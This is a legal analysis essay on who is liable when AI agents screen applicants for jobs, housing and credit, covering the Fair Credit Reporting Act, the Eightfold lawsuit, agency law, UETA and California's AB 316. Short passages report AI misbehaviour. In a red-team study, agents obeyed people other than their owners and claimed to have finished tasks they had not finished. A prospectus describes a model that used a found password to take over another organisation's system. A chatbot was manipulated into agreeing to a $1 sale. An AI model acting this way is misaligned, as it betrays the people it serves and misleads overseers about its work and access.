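Whether the model or the prompt is to blame is partly a factual question. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several open models decided whether to interview job applicants when the race and sex suggested by the résumés varied. With simple instructions, asking the models not to discriminate removed the gaps between groups. The gaps returned when the prompt looked more like a real employer's, with a company name, a description of its culture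 from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent.

Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. Wherever a gap appeared, the models selected Black applicants more often than white ones and women more often than men, the reverse of what Mobley alleges about race. Title VII protects white and male applicants too, and in 2025 the Supreme Court held unanimously that they don't face a heavier burden of proof. If an employer interviewed 30 percent of one group and 42 percent of another, the lower rate would be about 71 percent of the higher. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80 percent is generally evidence of adverse impact.

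Newer models have replaced the ones in the experiment and may behave differently. Still, the finding that ordinary details in a prompt can bring a bias back is a problem for both sides. The developer can argue that the employer's wording produced the gap, and the employer can reply that the wording was harmless and that the same kind of gap appeared in several models.

The models could also infer race from clues such as the college an applicant attended, much as in Lin's hypothetical. Their written reasoning didn't reveal this, so an employer that reviewed only the stated reasons would have missed the bias. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually below one, by editing the models' internal activity. An employer that sends prompts to a developer's model can't access that activity. It could find the gap by testing its own prompt, but it would need the developer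 to make that repair.

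## Credit reporting: when gathering facts about a person makes a consumer report

Someone turned down by an AI hiring agent may have a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The claim needs no proof of bias, and it doesn't depend on whether the AI's supplier was the employer's legal agent, which is the dispute in *Mobley v. Workday*. The Act can apply to the same file on the same woman whether a bank, a landlord or an employer reads it.

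### Agencies, furnishers and recipients

The best-known consumer reporting agencies are the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, but companies that screen tenants or check criminal records are usually agencies too. Furnishers send information to agencies, as a bank does when it reports a late payment. They must not report information they know is wrong, and they must investigate disputes that an agency passes on to them.

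The third role is the recipient, anyone who obtains a report to make a decision about someone, such as a lender, landlord or employer. The Act calls this party a "user", but that word could be confused with the person who instructs an AI agent. One business can fill several roles. A property manager is a recipient when it orders a screening report, and it becomes a furnisher if its agent sends tenants' rent records to a credit bureau.

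### The two definitions

The U.S. Code's definitions of "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" are circular. A consumer report has to come from a consumer reporting agency, and an agency is a business that gathers information in order to supply consumer reports. The definitions are easier to apply when broken into parts.

Apart from its source, a consumer report has three elements:

- It communicates information about an individual. Any form will do, including speech, so a chat reply or a bare number can qualify.
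- The information bears on the person's creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living.
- Someone uses it, expects to use it or collected it, at least in part, to judge the person's eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose the Act permits. Renting a home falls under the last of these.

An agency has four:

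- It is a person, which includes companies but not software.
- It charges fees or dues, or works as a nonprofit cooperative.
- It regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers.
- It does so for the purpose of supplying consumer reports to third parties.

Suppose a company hosts an AI agent for landlords. A landlord enters an applicant's name, and the agent searches the web, builds a file and rates the applicant from 1 to 10. The file contains news stories, social media posts and a former landlord's complaint, all of which bear on the applicant's character or reputation, and the landlord wants the rating to help choose a tenant. Compiling the file looks like assembling, and rating the applicant looks like evaluating. The company charges for the service and handles such requests every day. It can still argue that the landlord assembled the file using the company's software, or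 that its purpose wasn't to supply consumer reports.

A general-purpose assistant is less likely to meet the definition. A subscription is a fee, but if only one customer in 10,000 asks about a prospective tenant, the developer can say that it neither handles such requests regularly nor intends to. The developer of a free assistant can also argue that advertising revenue doesn't count as a fee, because the definition doesn't mention it.

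The Act also excludes from its definition of a consumer report any report that covers only the reporter's own transactions or experiences with someone, so a landlord can tell the next landlord that a tenant paid late. Adding web search results would take the report outside this exclusion. Another exclusion lets recruiters pass on what they learned by interviewing a candidate's friends or colleagues, provided the candidate agreed beforehand. A recruiter's AI agent might qualify if it interviewed referees with the candidate's consent, but a file compiled from web pages without telling the candidate would not.

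### Own files and other people's files

A property manager that searches the web for information about its own applicants and keeps the results isn't a consumer reporting agency, because it supplies nothing to a third party. The applicants have no right under this Act to see those files or correct them. Using an AI agent doesn't change that if the manager runs the software itself. If another company hosts the agent, the manager may be receiving a consumer report from that company without realising it.

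In a 2024 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a developer that scored workers for an employer could be assembling or evaluating information if it drew on sources other than that employer, such as public data or its other customers' records. The bureau rescinded the circular in 2025, but the distinction is still useful, because a program that brings in outside facts does some of the work of a background-check company, unlike one that only sorts an employer's own records.

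The manager could also become a consumer reporting agency itself. If its AI agent sends a deposit lender web files on the tenants it refers, the manager is regularly passing information it assembled to a third party for use in credit decisions. The referral fee makes it hard to argue that the manager provides the files for free, although it can argue that the lender is paying for the introduction and not the file.

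An agent might instead buy reports from two screening companies and merge them into one answer. Under the Act, a business that does this for others without keeping its own database of the results is a reseller. Resellers are consumer reporting agencies, but they have somewhat lighter duties when someone disputes a fact.

### Fannie Mae's software

The most useful appeals court ruling on software is the Ninth Circuit's *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, licenses them a program called Desktop Underwriter, which predicts whether Fannie Mae will buy a particular loan. The lender enters the borrower's details and imports a credit report, and the program applies Fannie Mae's published criteria without anyone at Fannie Mae looking at the individual result.

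Richard and Kristin Zabriskie had defaulted on a mortgage and sold the home for less than they owed. Fannie Mae's criteria required a two-year wait after such a sale and a seven-year wait after a foreclosure. The Zabriskies waited two years and applied to refinance another home, but three of the eight results that lenders obtained listed a foreclosure. The program had treated a payment code from a credit bureau as a sign of one. The trial judge ruled that Fannie Mae was a consumer reporting agency. A jury awarded the couple $30,000, and the judge added about $721,000 for legal fees and costs.

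The Ninth Circuit reversed this by two votes to one. The majority read "for the purpose of" as requiring a specific intent to supply consumer reports, and concluded that Fannie Mae intended only to tell lenders which loans it would buy, even though some lenders also relied on the answer when deciding whether to lend. The majority added that an agency must deal with consumers directly, for example by explaining their files to them, and that Congress had designed Fannie Mae to deal only with lenders. Judge Robert Lasnik dissented, arguing that Fannie Mae took on an agency's responsibilities when it went beyond a recommendation and reported a foreclosure.

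The court issued two versions of this opinion, and the difference matters to anyone who sells an AI agent. In the January version, according to Justia's summary of *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), the court also held that Fannie Mae didn't regularly assemble or evaluate information. Software companies could have relied on that holding whatever their purpose. In the October version, which replaced the January one, the court assumed that Fannie Mae did assemble or evaluate information and decided the case on purpose alone. The Ninth Circuit therefore hasn't settled whether a program's maker assembles the information its customers put into it.

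### The case against Eightfold

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Eightfold sells software that ranks candidates for large employers. Kistler, who has worked in product and project management for about 19 years, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through a web address that contained Eightfold's name. She didn't get an interview.

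Their lawyers, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, set out the theory in the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*. The software starts with the applicant's résumé and the employer's records, and allegedly adds information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. A language model compares the applicant's past jobs and skills with the vacancy. Other calculations measure seniority, how similar past employers are to this one, and how closely the applicant resembles the employer's successful staff. A final model, trained on tens of millions of earlier pairs of candidates and jobs with known outcomes, combines these into a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Employers typically read only the applications with scores near the top.

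The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold assembles data by collecting it, evaluates the data by scoring it, and does so for third parties, the employers. They cite Eightfold's privacy policy as evidence that the reports describe personal characteristics, because it mentions inferences about candidates' attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. The software also labels people "team player" or "introvert", according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The complaint is less specific about the two women, alleging only "upon information and belief" that Eightfold gathered Kistler's social media profiles, location data and browsing activity.

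Eightfold disputes this, saying its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or that its customers provide. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act does not apply to software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). On this account, Eightfold makes a program that employers build into their own personnel systems, and each employer is evaluating its own applicants.

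*Zabriskie* helps Eightfold less than it seems to. Fannie Mae was a prospective buyer of the loan, so its software described a decision Fannie Mae itself would make. Eightfold is not the employer, and a Match Score is of little use except to help someone else choose whom to hire. That makes it harder for Eightfold to deny that it has the necessary purpose. Its better argument is that employers do the assembling and evaluating, a question the amended opinion left open.

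An earlier ruling from the same federal district supports the claim that applicants volunteered their data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015) dismissed a case about a LinkedIn tool that showed employers which LinkedIn members had once worked alongside an applicant. The judge reasoned in part that members had given LinkedIn their job histories to publish them. Applicants likewise send their résumés to Eightfold's customers to be read. But that reasoning doesn't cover facts the applicant never submitted, and it is harder to apply to a prediction of how well the person will do.

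A score also has to be about the person to count as a consumer report. In a 2020 case (order on Justia), a visitor to a Tesla showroom complained that Experian had given Tesla a marketing score for him. The judge dismissed the claim because the visitor hadn't adequately alleged that the score, which Experian based on aggregate data, was a consumer report. The ruling might cover an AI agent that guesses an applicant's income from a postcode, but it is harder to apply to a system that ranks named applicants.

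ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, expects the source of the inputs to matter a good deal. If they come mostly from the employer, a court could see Eightfold's software as an internal tool. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that the lawsuit's whole theory stretches developers' responsibility too far and that legislators should settle the matter. The complaint argues that Congress had computers in mind from the start. In the 1970 debate, one speaker warned that people's characters could be reduced to "blips" in an unthinking machine. TechTarget's objection has some force for a program that only sorts résumés, but much less for one that searches for outside information, because secret files from outside sources were the problem that led to the Act.

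Eightfold moved the case from state to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion on 4 August. She hadn't ruled by early September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), and appears not to have ruled since. The ruling matters to many employers. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) cites an estimate that 87 percent of companies use AI-driven tools in recruitment, although many of those tools don't score anyone.

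### The duties that follow

If a supplier is a consumer reporting agency, duties fall on both the supplier and its customers.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible purpose | Agency and recipient | Supply or obtain a report only for a reason the Act permits; the agency must check who is asking and why |
| Accuracy | Agency | Follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" |
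| Old information | Agency | Generally leave out adverse items more than seven years old, other than convictions |
| Disclosure and authorisation | Employer | Tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission before ordering a report |
| Notice before adverse action | Employer | Send the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of rights before acting on it |
| Notice after adverse action | Any recipient | Name the agency and explain the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors |
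| Access and disputes | Agency | Show people their files and the sources, and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days |

Employers have more duties than landlords or lenders. Before an agency may supply a report for employment purposes, the U.S. Code requires the employer to certify that it has made the disclosure, has obtained permission and will send the advance notice. Landlords and lenders have to send a notice only after the decision. A lender's notice under this Act is separate from the one that Regulation B requires, though one letter can contain both.

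The advance notice is hard to combine with instant automated rejection. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that the employer must wait a reasonable period between the two notices. The applicant can use that time to point out that the criminal record belongs to somebody else. An AI agent that emails a refusal five minutes after reading a report removes that chance, even if the report is correct. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* points out that the employer can't avoid these duties by leaving the decision to software.

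The permissible-purpose rule would be the hardest for a general-purpose assistant to follow. A consumer reporting agency has to know why each customer wants a report, but people ask assistants about named individuals for all sorts of reasons and seldom explain them. An employer may get a report to check an applicant, for example, but curiosity about a neighbour isn't a permissible purpose. A developer that counted as a consumer reporting agency would have to verify the reason before its agent answered, or stop the agent from compiling such files.

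### Invented facts

A conventional agency gets facts from records, and its typical error is to attach a record to the wrong person. In the events behind *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), TransUnion compared consumers' first and last names, but not their dates of birth, with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, the dealer saw a warning that he might be on the list and refused to sell to him. Anyone could trace that mistake to a particular list and a bad matching rule.

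A language model can make the same error by merging the records of two people who share a name. It can also state something that appears in none of its sources, such as an eviction that never happened, because it generates plausible text rather than copying entries from a database. The invented eviction has no source to disclose when the applicant asks for the file.

Disputes raise the same difficulty. An agency normally checks a disputed item with the furnisher that reported it. If the furnisher can't verify the item, the agency must delete it, and may restore it only if the furnisher certifies that it is accurate. A fact the model invented has no furnisher to check with. The supplier can delete the sentence from the stored file, but the model may write it again the next time a landlord asks about the same applicant.

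Small error rates also add up. Suppose an agent gets one fact in 200 wrong and each file contains 20 facts. If the errors are independent, about 90 percent of files (0.995 to the 20th power) would have no errors. Of 1,000 applicants, roughly 95 would have something false in their files.

The Act requires an agency's procedures to be reasonable, so one invented fact doesn't prove a violation. A supplier that knows its model sometimes invents things, and sends out the text unchecked, would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable. It could instead require a link to a source for every statement, run a separate check that the source supports it, and match at least a name and date of birth before attaching a record to anyone. These precautions are ordinary in background screening, but they slow the agent down, and speed is part of its appeal.

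The accuracy of a score is harder to judge than the accuracy of a fact. *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*, by Maatman, Riley and McCormack, describes a 2023 ruling in which a federal judge in Georgia let plaintiffs pursue a claim that Equifax had broken the accuracy duty by giving out wrong credit scores. The judge distinguished the earlier cases Equifax cited, which involved scores that were misleading but correctly reported. If an AI agent rates an applicant 4 out of 10 for reliability, there may be no correct value to compare the rating with. The applicant would have a better case by showing that the rating relied on false information than by arguing that it should have been a 7.

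### Whether a disclaimer helps

The definition of a consumer report depends on purpose, so a disclaimer is evidence of what a company intended. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a man lost a job opportunity at Georgia's health department after a search on a Thomson Reuters platform wrongly showed a theft conviction. The company's contracts prohibited customers from using the platform to judge eligibility for employment, and the company took steps to enforce this. The Second Circuit held that Thomson Reuters wasn't a consumer reporting agency because it didn't intend to supply consumer reports. The Ninth Circuit relied on that reasoning in *Zabriskie*.

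The Federal Trade Commission has obtained settlements in cases where the disclaimer didn't match the business, including those over Filiquarian's phone apps and Spokeo. In 2023 the background-report sites TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate agreed to pay $5.8 million over allegations that included operating as consumer reporting agencies while stating that they weren't.

An acceptable use policy that prohibits tenant and job screening protects a developer well if its agent usually refuses such requests, but poorly if the agent carries them out and the developer advertises the results. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" protects the developer even less, because it doesn't address the purpose of the information. If the developer is a consumer reporting agency, it must follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, and telling landlords to expect errors doesn't count as such a procedure.

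### Damages

A person who proves a wilful violation can recover either their actual losses or, without proving any loss, between $100 and $1,000. The court can add punitive damages, and the violator also pays the person's legal fees. For a negligent violation, the person can recover only actual losses and legal fees. If a supplier wilfully broke the Act in scoring 100,000 applicants, a class action covering all of them would put damages between $10 million and $100 million, before punitive damages.

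Two Supreme Court decisions make such totals harder to reach. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Court held that wilful violations include reckless ones, but that a company isn't reckless if it follows a reasonable though mistaken reading of an unclear provision. So Eightfold could lose on the definition and still owe no minimum damages, especially as the federal bureau has withdrawn the circular that was closest to the plaintiffs' view. In *Ramirez*, the Court ruled that only the 1,853 class members whose reports had gone to outside businesses could sue in federal court over the false alerts. The other 6,332 couldn't, because no outside business had seen the errors in their files.

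Kistler and Bhaumik also rely on a California statute on investigative reports, which lets each person recover $10,000 if their actual losses are smaller. That minimum isn't available in class actions, so applicants have a stronger reason to sue individually.

H.R. 5775, a House bill, would cap damages under the federal Act. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already caps punitive damages in class actions at $500,000 or 1 percent of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less. A $500,000 limit on the whole award in the example above would leave each of the 100,000 applicants with at most $5. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

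## Who answers when the agent acts: developer, deployer or user

Eightfold, Workday and CoreLogic have all argued in their defense that their customers evaluate applicants or make the decisions. CoreLogic won its housing appeal largely on that argument, while the other two cases are undecided. Each statute defines differently who must comply, but the courts keep relying on the same few facts, so anyone working out who is responsible for an agent's act can collect those facts before consulting the statutes.

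### Five questions about each act

| Question | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the purpose? | The instructions and the product's advertising | The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies only to information supplied for certain purposes |
| Who could control the act? | Criteria, settings and approval steps | Control helps to separate a company that decides from one that supplies a tool |
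| Who supplied the data? | The source of each fact | A supplier that adds outside facts may be a consumer reporting agency |
| Who received money, and for what? | Contracts and referral fees | Payment can trigger licensing rules and is part of some definitions |
| Who dealt with the person affected? | The name on the messages | That party usually made the statement and often owes the notice |

No statute contains this list. The answers are evidence, but each statute's definitions determine who the regulated party is. The answers may point to different companies, and more than one can be liable for the same act, as a landlord and its leasing company can be under the Fair Housing Act.

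Control is the hardest of these to pin down, because different companies exercise it at different times. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's provider, which supplies the model, from its owner, who sets it up and can change its permissions. The provider influences the agent through training and built-in limits, and the owner does so through instructions, tools and settings. A developer therefore has a lot of influence over how an agent usually behaves, but little over which applicants a particular property manager rejects. Sector law mostly concerns those rejections, so the deployer is the natural place to start. The case against the developer gets stronger if the deployer left the criteria to the model.

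Suppose a mother of two asks one company's assistant to find her an apartment. The assistant searches a second company's listings, then writes to a third company's leasing chatbot. The listings company leaves out a building whose owner prefers tenants without children, and the chatbot falsely replies that another building is full because she has children. The listings company chose the filter and supplied the data, so it and the owner who wanted the omission are the first candidates for liability for it. The leasing company is responsible for the false reply. The assistant's developer has probably done nothing that the Fair Housing Act prohibits, unless its own model dropped the building from the results. Only a log of the original search results would show whether the listings company or the assistant left it out.

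### Software as an instrument

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an AI agent can't be a legal agent, as a leasing company can, because a legal agent has to be a person, able to hold rights and owe obligations. This rules out the simpler approach of treating the AI as a legal agent and holding its principal responsible for everything it does. The official comments, published in 2006, describe computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody expected, the consequences for its user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned.

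For most sector duties, the instrument rule makes it easy to attribute the act. A lender that must send a notice within 30 days misses the deadline if its agent doesn't send it, even if no employee was careless.

When a claim depends on carelessness, treating the AI agent as equipment rather than as an employee can help the deployer. An employer is liable if its driver negligently hits someone at work, even if it hired and trained the driver well. But if the brakes fail on a properly maintained car, the car's owner usually isn't liable, although the manufacturer may be. A company whose well-tested agent makes a rare mistake could argue that the mistake is like a brake failure. If a court agreed, the injured person would have to show that the company chose, tested or supervised the agent badly.

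Responsibility was easy to assign in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

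Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, read the case as a direct refusal to treat an AI system as a responsible party in its own right. The case is a useful example, but it doesn't bind any American court. The tribunal decided it on the basis of negligent misrepresentation and didn't hold that a company must keep every promise its chatbot makes.

Agency law can still help with such promises. A legal agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words and conduct reasonably lead it to believe the principal wants. Blycha and colleagues explain that this includes whatever is reasonably incidental to the task. Courts can't easily determine what a program reasonably believed, but they can examine what its instructions allowed. If a renter tells an agent to find apartments under $1,600 and book viewings, those instructions cover writing to property managers but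 not signing a lease.

Apparent authority binds a principal if something it did gave an outsider good reason to believe that someone could act on its behalf. A landlord that puts a chatbot on its website, labels it "leasing agent" and lets it quote rents has given applicants such a reason. Since the chatbot isn't a legal agent, a court might instead treat its offer as the landlord's own statement and ask what a reasonable applicant would have understood, which should usually lead to the same result.

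The applicant's belief has to be reasonable, however. In December 2023, a man got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The dealer didn't sell it to him, and a court would be very unlikely to order the sale.

The same limit applies when someone deliberately manipulates an agent. An applicant who gets an agent to waive a deposit by posing as the landlord can't reasonably believe that the real landlord agreed. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. The researchers were looking for failures, so the experiment doesn't show how common these are, and newer models may resist better.

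### Contracts that software makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 both include contract rules for software. They use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but such a program isn't a legal agent.

Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing. E-SIGN, which is narrower, prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent formed it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

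The difficult part is deciding whose act it was. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) attributes a signature to a person if it was that person's act, and its official comments treat a program as a tool of whoever uses it. Courts had already taken this view of much simpler machines. In 1972 the Tenth Circuit held State Farm to a car insurance policy that its computer had reinstated, although the company said the reinstatement was an error.

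The drafters of UETA assumed that programs would act only as programmed, but predicted that AI might one day let them act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld trades between programs on a cryptocurrency exchange, even though a fault had produced prices about 250 times the market rate. Because the programs always gave the same output for the same input, the court looked at what their programmers knew. Blycha and colleagues note the dissenting judge's view that crediting a program with its programmer's intention is a legal fiction. That fiction is harder to maintain when software does things no one had in mind, such as when a language model agrees to a rent that neither the landlord nor the AI developer set in advance.

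Treating software as a tool could therefore bind its user more tightly than agency law would. Suppose the agent signs a twelve-month lease for the renter who asked only for viewings. A human assistant who did this would have had no actual authority, and the landlord could enforce the lease only if the renter had done something to suggest that the assistant had authority. If the signature counts as the renter's own act, performed with a tool, the landlord has a much better case. The renter's best reply is that the agent's act was not "attributable" to them because it went beyond their instructions. That reply is weaker if they gave the agent their identity documents and payment details, since a landlord could take this as permission to sign.

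Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in the prospectus for its planned share offering that it is uncertain when, and whether, an agent's actions can legally bind the person or organisation that deployed it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It also said it isn't settled whether those actions count as a product, a service or something else. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), which carries the Reuters report on the prospectus, adds that Anthropic expects possible claims from customers and users.

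Companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, because investors can sue over omitted risks. The disclosure is still a fair description of contract law, but it is less relevant to sector law, which seldom depends on whether a contract exists. A landlord whose agent turns away a family with children has broken the Fair Housing Act even though no one signed a contract.

It is unclear how much the difference between a product and a service would matter to someone refused a loan, because product liability law mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and courts usually don't allow claims under it for purely financial loss.

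### When the agent works for the consumer

A consumer who uses an agent to find a home, a loan or a job has almost none of the duties discussed so far, because they aren't a creditor, a landlord or an employer. They can have the agent rank lenders, ignore most of them and give no reasons. The company behind the assistant doesn't automatically have the same freedom, because it may be referring borrowers or steering renters in the course of its business. If it charges to turn users' bank records into summaries for lenders, it may also have to argue that it is only passing on what the users asked it to send.

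A business owes a consumer the same duties when the consumer acts through an agent. A lender that accepts an application from a borrower's agent still can't discriminate against the borrower, and must notify the borrower if it refuses. But the agent may keep that notice from reaching the borrower. Lenders can send the notice electronically only if they follow E-SIGN's consent rules, which require the consumer to consent in a way that reasonably demonstrates they can open such records. If an agent ticked the consent box and gave its own email address, the lender knows only that the agent can open them.

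Landlords and employers may not want to deal with agents. A general rule that applicants must fill in the form themselves is probably lawful, but it could be a problem for someone who uses an agent because a disability makes the form difficult. The Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act require reasonable accommodations, and accepting the agent's form would usually cost very little.

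The greater risk to consumers comes from mistakes. Suppose a woman earns $48,000 a year and asks her agent to apply for a loan. The agent adds up the past year's deposits in her bank account, including $12,000 her brother sent towards repairs to their mother's house. It enters her income as $60,000, and she never sees the figure. The lender approves the loan at a rate it offers only to people who earn more than $55,000.

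The borrower probably hasn't committed a crime if she didn't know the application was false, because the federal statute on false statements to banks covers people who make them "knowingly". Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, though. The lender may still be able to cancel the loan, because under general contract law even an innocent misrepresentation can make a contract voidable if it was material and the other side was justified in relying on it. A lender that had her payslips would have a harder time showing that its reliance was justified. If the application included a statement that everything in it was true and the agent submitted it in her name, she may have trouble disowning it, since courts generally hold people to documents they sign without reading.

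A human broker who made up the figure would be committing fraud, and the lender could sue. Here nobody lied, and the lender has no contract with the agent's developer, so it would have to persuade a court that the developer owed it a duty of care. The woman does have a contract with the developer, but its terms may limit what she can recover. In practice, she is the most likely to bear the loss.

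UETA's rule for mistakes may not protect a consumer whose own software makes the error, because the rule covers errors by an "individual", which means a human being. It lets a person undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also act promptly and not benefit from what they received. The rule was meant for cases like someone typing 100 instead of 10 into a shop's website.

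Showing the consumer the income figure before submission would prevent many of these errors. It would also make her more clearly responsible for any that remain, since a false income that she has read and approved looks much more like a knowing misstatement. A confirmation button that doesn't display the income should have less effect, because she would approve the application without seeing the error.

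### What use policies can shift

Developers try to settle some of these questions in advance through their terms. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", and list housing, employment and credit among those areas. Google's policy also requires human supervision for automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in such areas. Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 set extra requirements for high-risk uses, including loan approvals, résumé screening and decisions on eligibility for housing. A qualified professional had to review the output, and the customer had to disclose the use of AI.

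Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that the Anthropic requirements apply only to consumer-facing outputs. They clearly cover a chatbot that tells a renter whether they qualify, but probably not a ranked list that only the property manager sees, even though the list may also determine the outcome of the renter's application. The people sector law protects often never see the output.

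Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also leave business customers to judge whether the model's answers suit their purpose and when a person should check them. Customers must tell their own users to check factual statements independently. That warning could have helped Air Canada, whose chatbot gave Moffatt no reason to doubt it. The tribunal saw no reason he should have checked one part of the airline's website against another.

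Anthropic prohibits individual users from using its services, or the actions its agents take, to deceive anyone. A borrower who tells the agent to inflate their income breaks this rule, but one whose agent misreads a bank statement doesn't. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, interprets Anthropic's consumer terms as leaving users fully responsible for what the agent does, but notes that the law on this is unsettled.

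These terms let the developer close a customer's account and can determine which of the two pays if the customer's use causes a loss. They can also be evidence about the developer's own role. In *Mobley*, the plaintiff's theory is that employers handed their screening to Workday, and a developer whose terms forbid unsupervised hiring decisions can argue that it never agreed to make any. That argument is more convincing if the developer enforces the terms. If it promotes recruitment features and never checks how customers use them, a court could give the terms as little weight as the FTC gave Filiquarian's warning.

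A developer's terms of use can't take away the rights of a rejected applicant, who never agreed to them. An employer that breaks the developer's policy by letting an agent reject applicants without human review has the same liability under Title VII as it would without the policy, and may also be in breach of contract. An employer that follows the policy can still be liable, because human review doesn't make a discriminatory practice lawful. Colorado's AI law is unusual in giving a developer's use policy some legal weight of its own.

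A contract between companies might not shift the cost of a discrimination claim. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer who owed back pay under Title VII had no federal right to make the unions contribute, even though the unions had negotiated the unequal wages. In 2010 the Fourth Circuit stopped a property developer from recovering the cost of a fair housing settlement from its architect, reasoning that companies that could pass on the whole cost would have less reason to comply. The Ninth Circuit allowed a similar claim under disability law in 2017. A landlord may therefore be able to enforce a supplier's promise to reimburse it in California but not in Virginia.

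A contractual cap on liability binds the customer who accepted it, but has no effect on an applicant or a lender that the agent harmed. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has barred the kind of argument that Air Canada made. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers developers, deployers and users.

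The statute bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but they can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault. Suppose a property manager's agent begins rejecting applicants with foreign surnames after a model update. In a California court, the manager could still show that the developer changed the model without warning, that the manager's own tests before the update found no problem, and that the manager stopped using the agent within a day. Under a disparate impact claim, most of this evidence would matter only to the remedy, because good faith is not a defence to the claim itself.

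AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create a new duty, so a developer that isn't a creditor under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't become one. AB 316 should matter most in claims under California law, such as those for negligence or under the state's employment discrimination statute, because federal law determines the defences to federal claims.

The effect of barring the defense that "the AI did it" will probably depend on foreseeability. A defendant may make nearly the same argument by saying that no reasonable company would have predicted what the AI did. Blycha and colleagues have a good answer to this. In negligence law, a defendant usually has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. On that view, an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. A landlord can predict that a screening agent will wrongly reject someone, even if it can't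 predict which applicant.

Developers' own disclosures also make it harder for them to argue that they could not foresee an agent exceeding its instructions. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic anticipates claims for negligence, defective products and failure to warn in its public filing. The filing also describes an early model that kept working on an impossible test task, found a stored password, and used it to take control of another organisation's system. A small landlord who bought a screening tool and had no reason to read the developer's safety reports could more plausibly argue that it did not foresee such behaviour.

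Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson drew a similar distinction in September. According to Free Press Journal, he rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own, and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should answer for a result they couldn't foresee. AB 316 doesn't resolve that question, because users can still raise their lack of fault as a defence wherever the underlying claim requires fault.

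## Laws that cover several sectors at once: Colorado, California and the European Union

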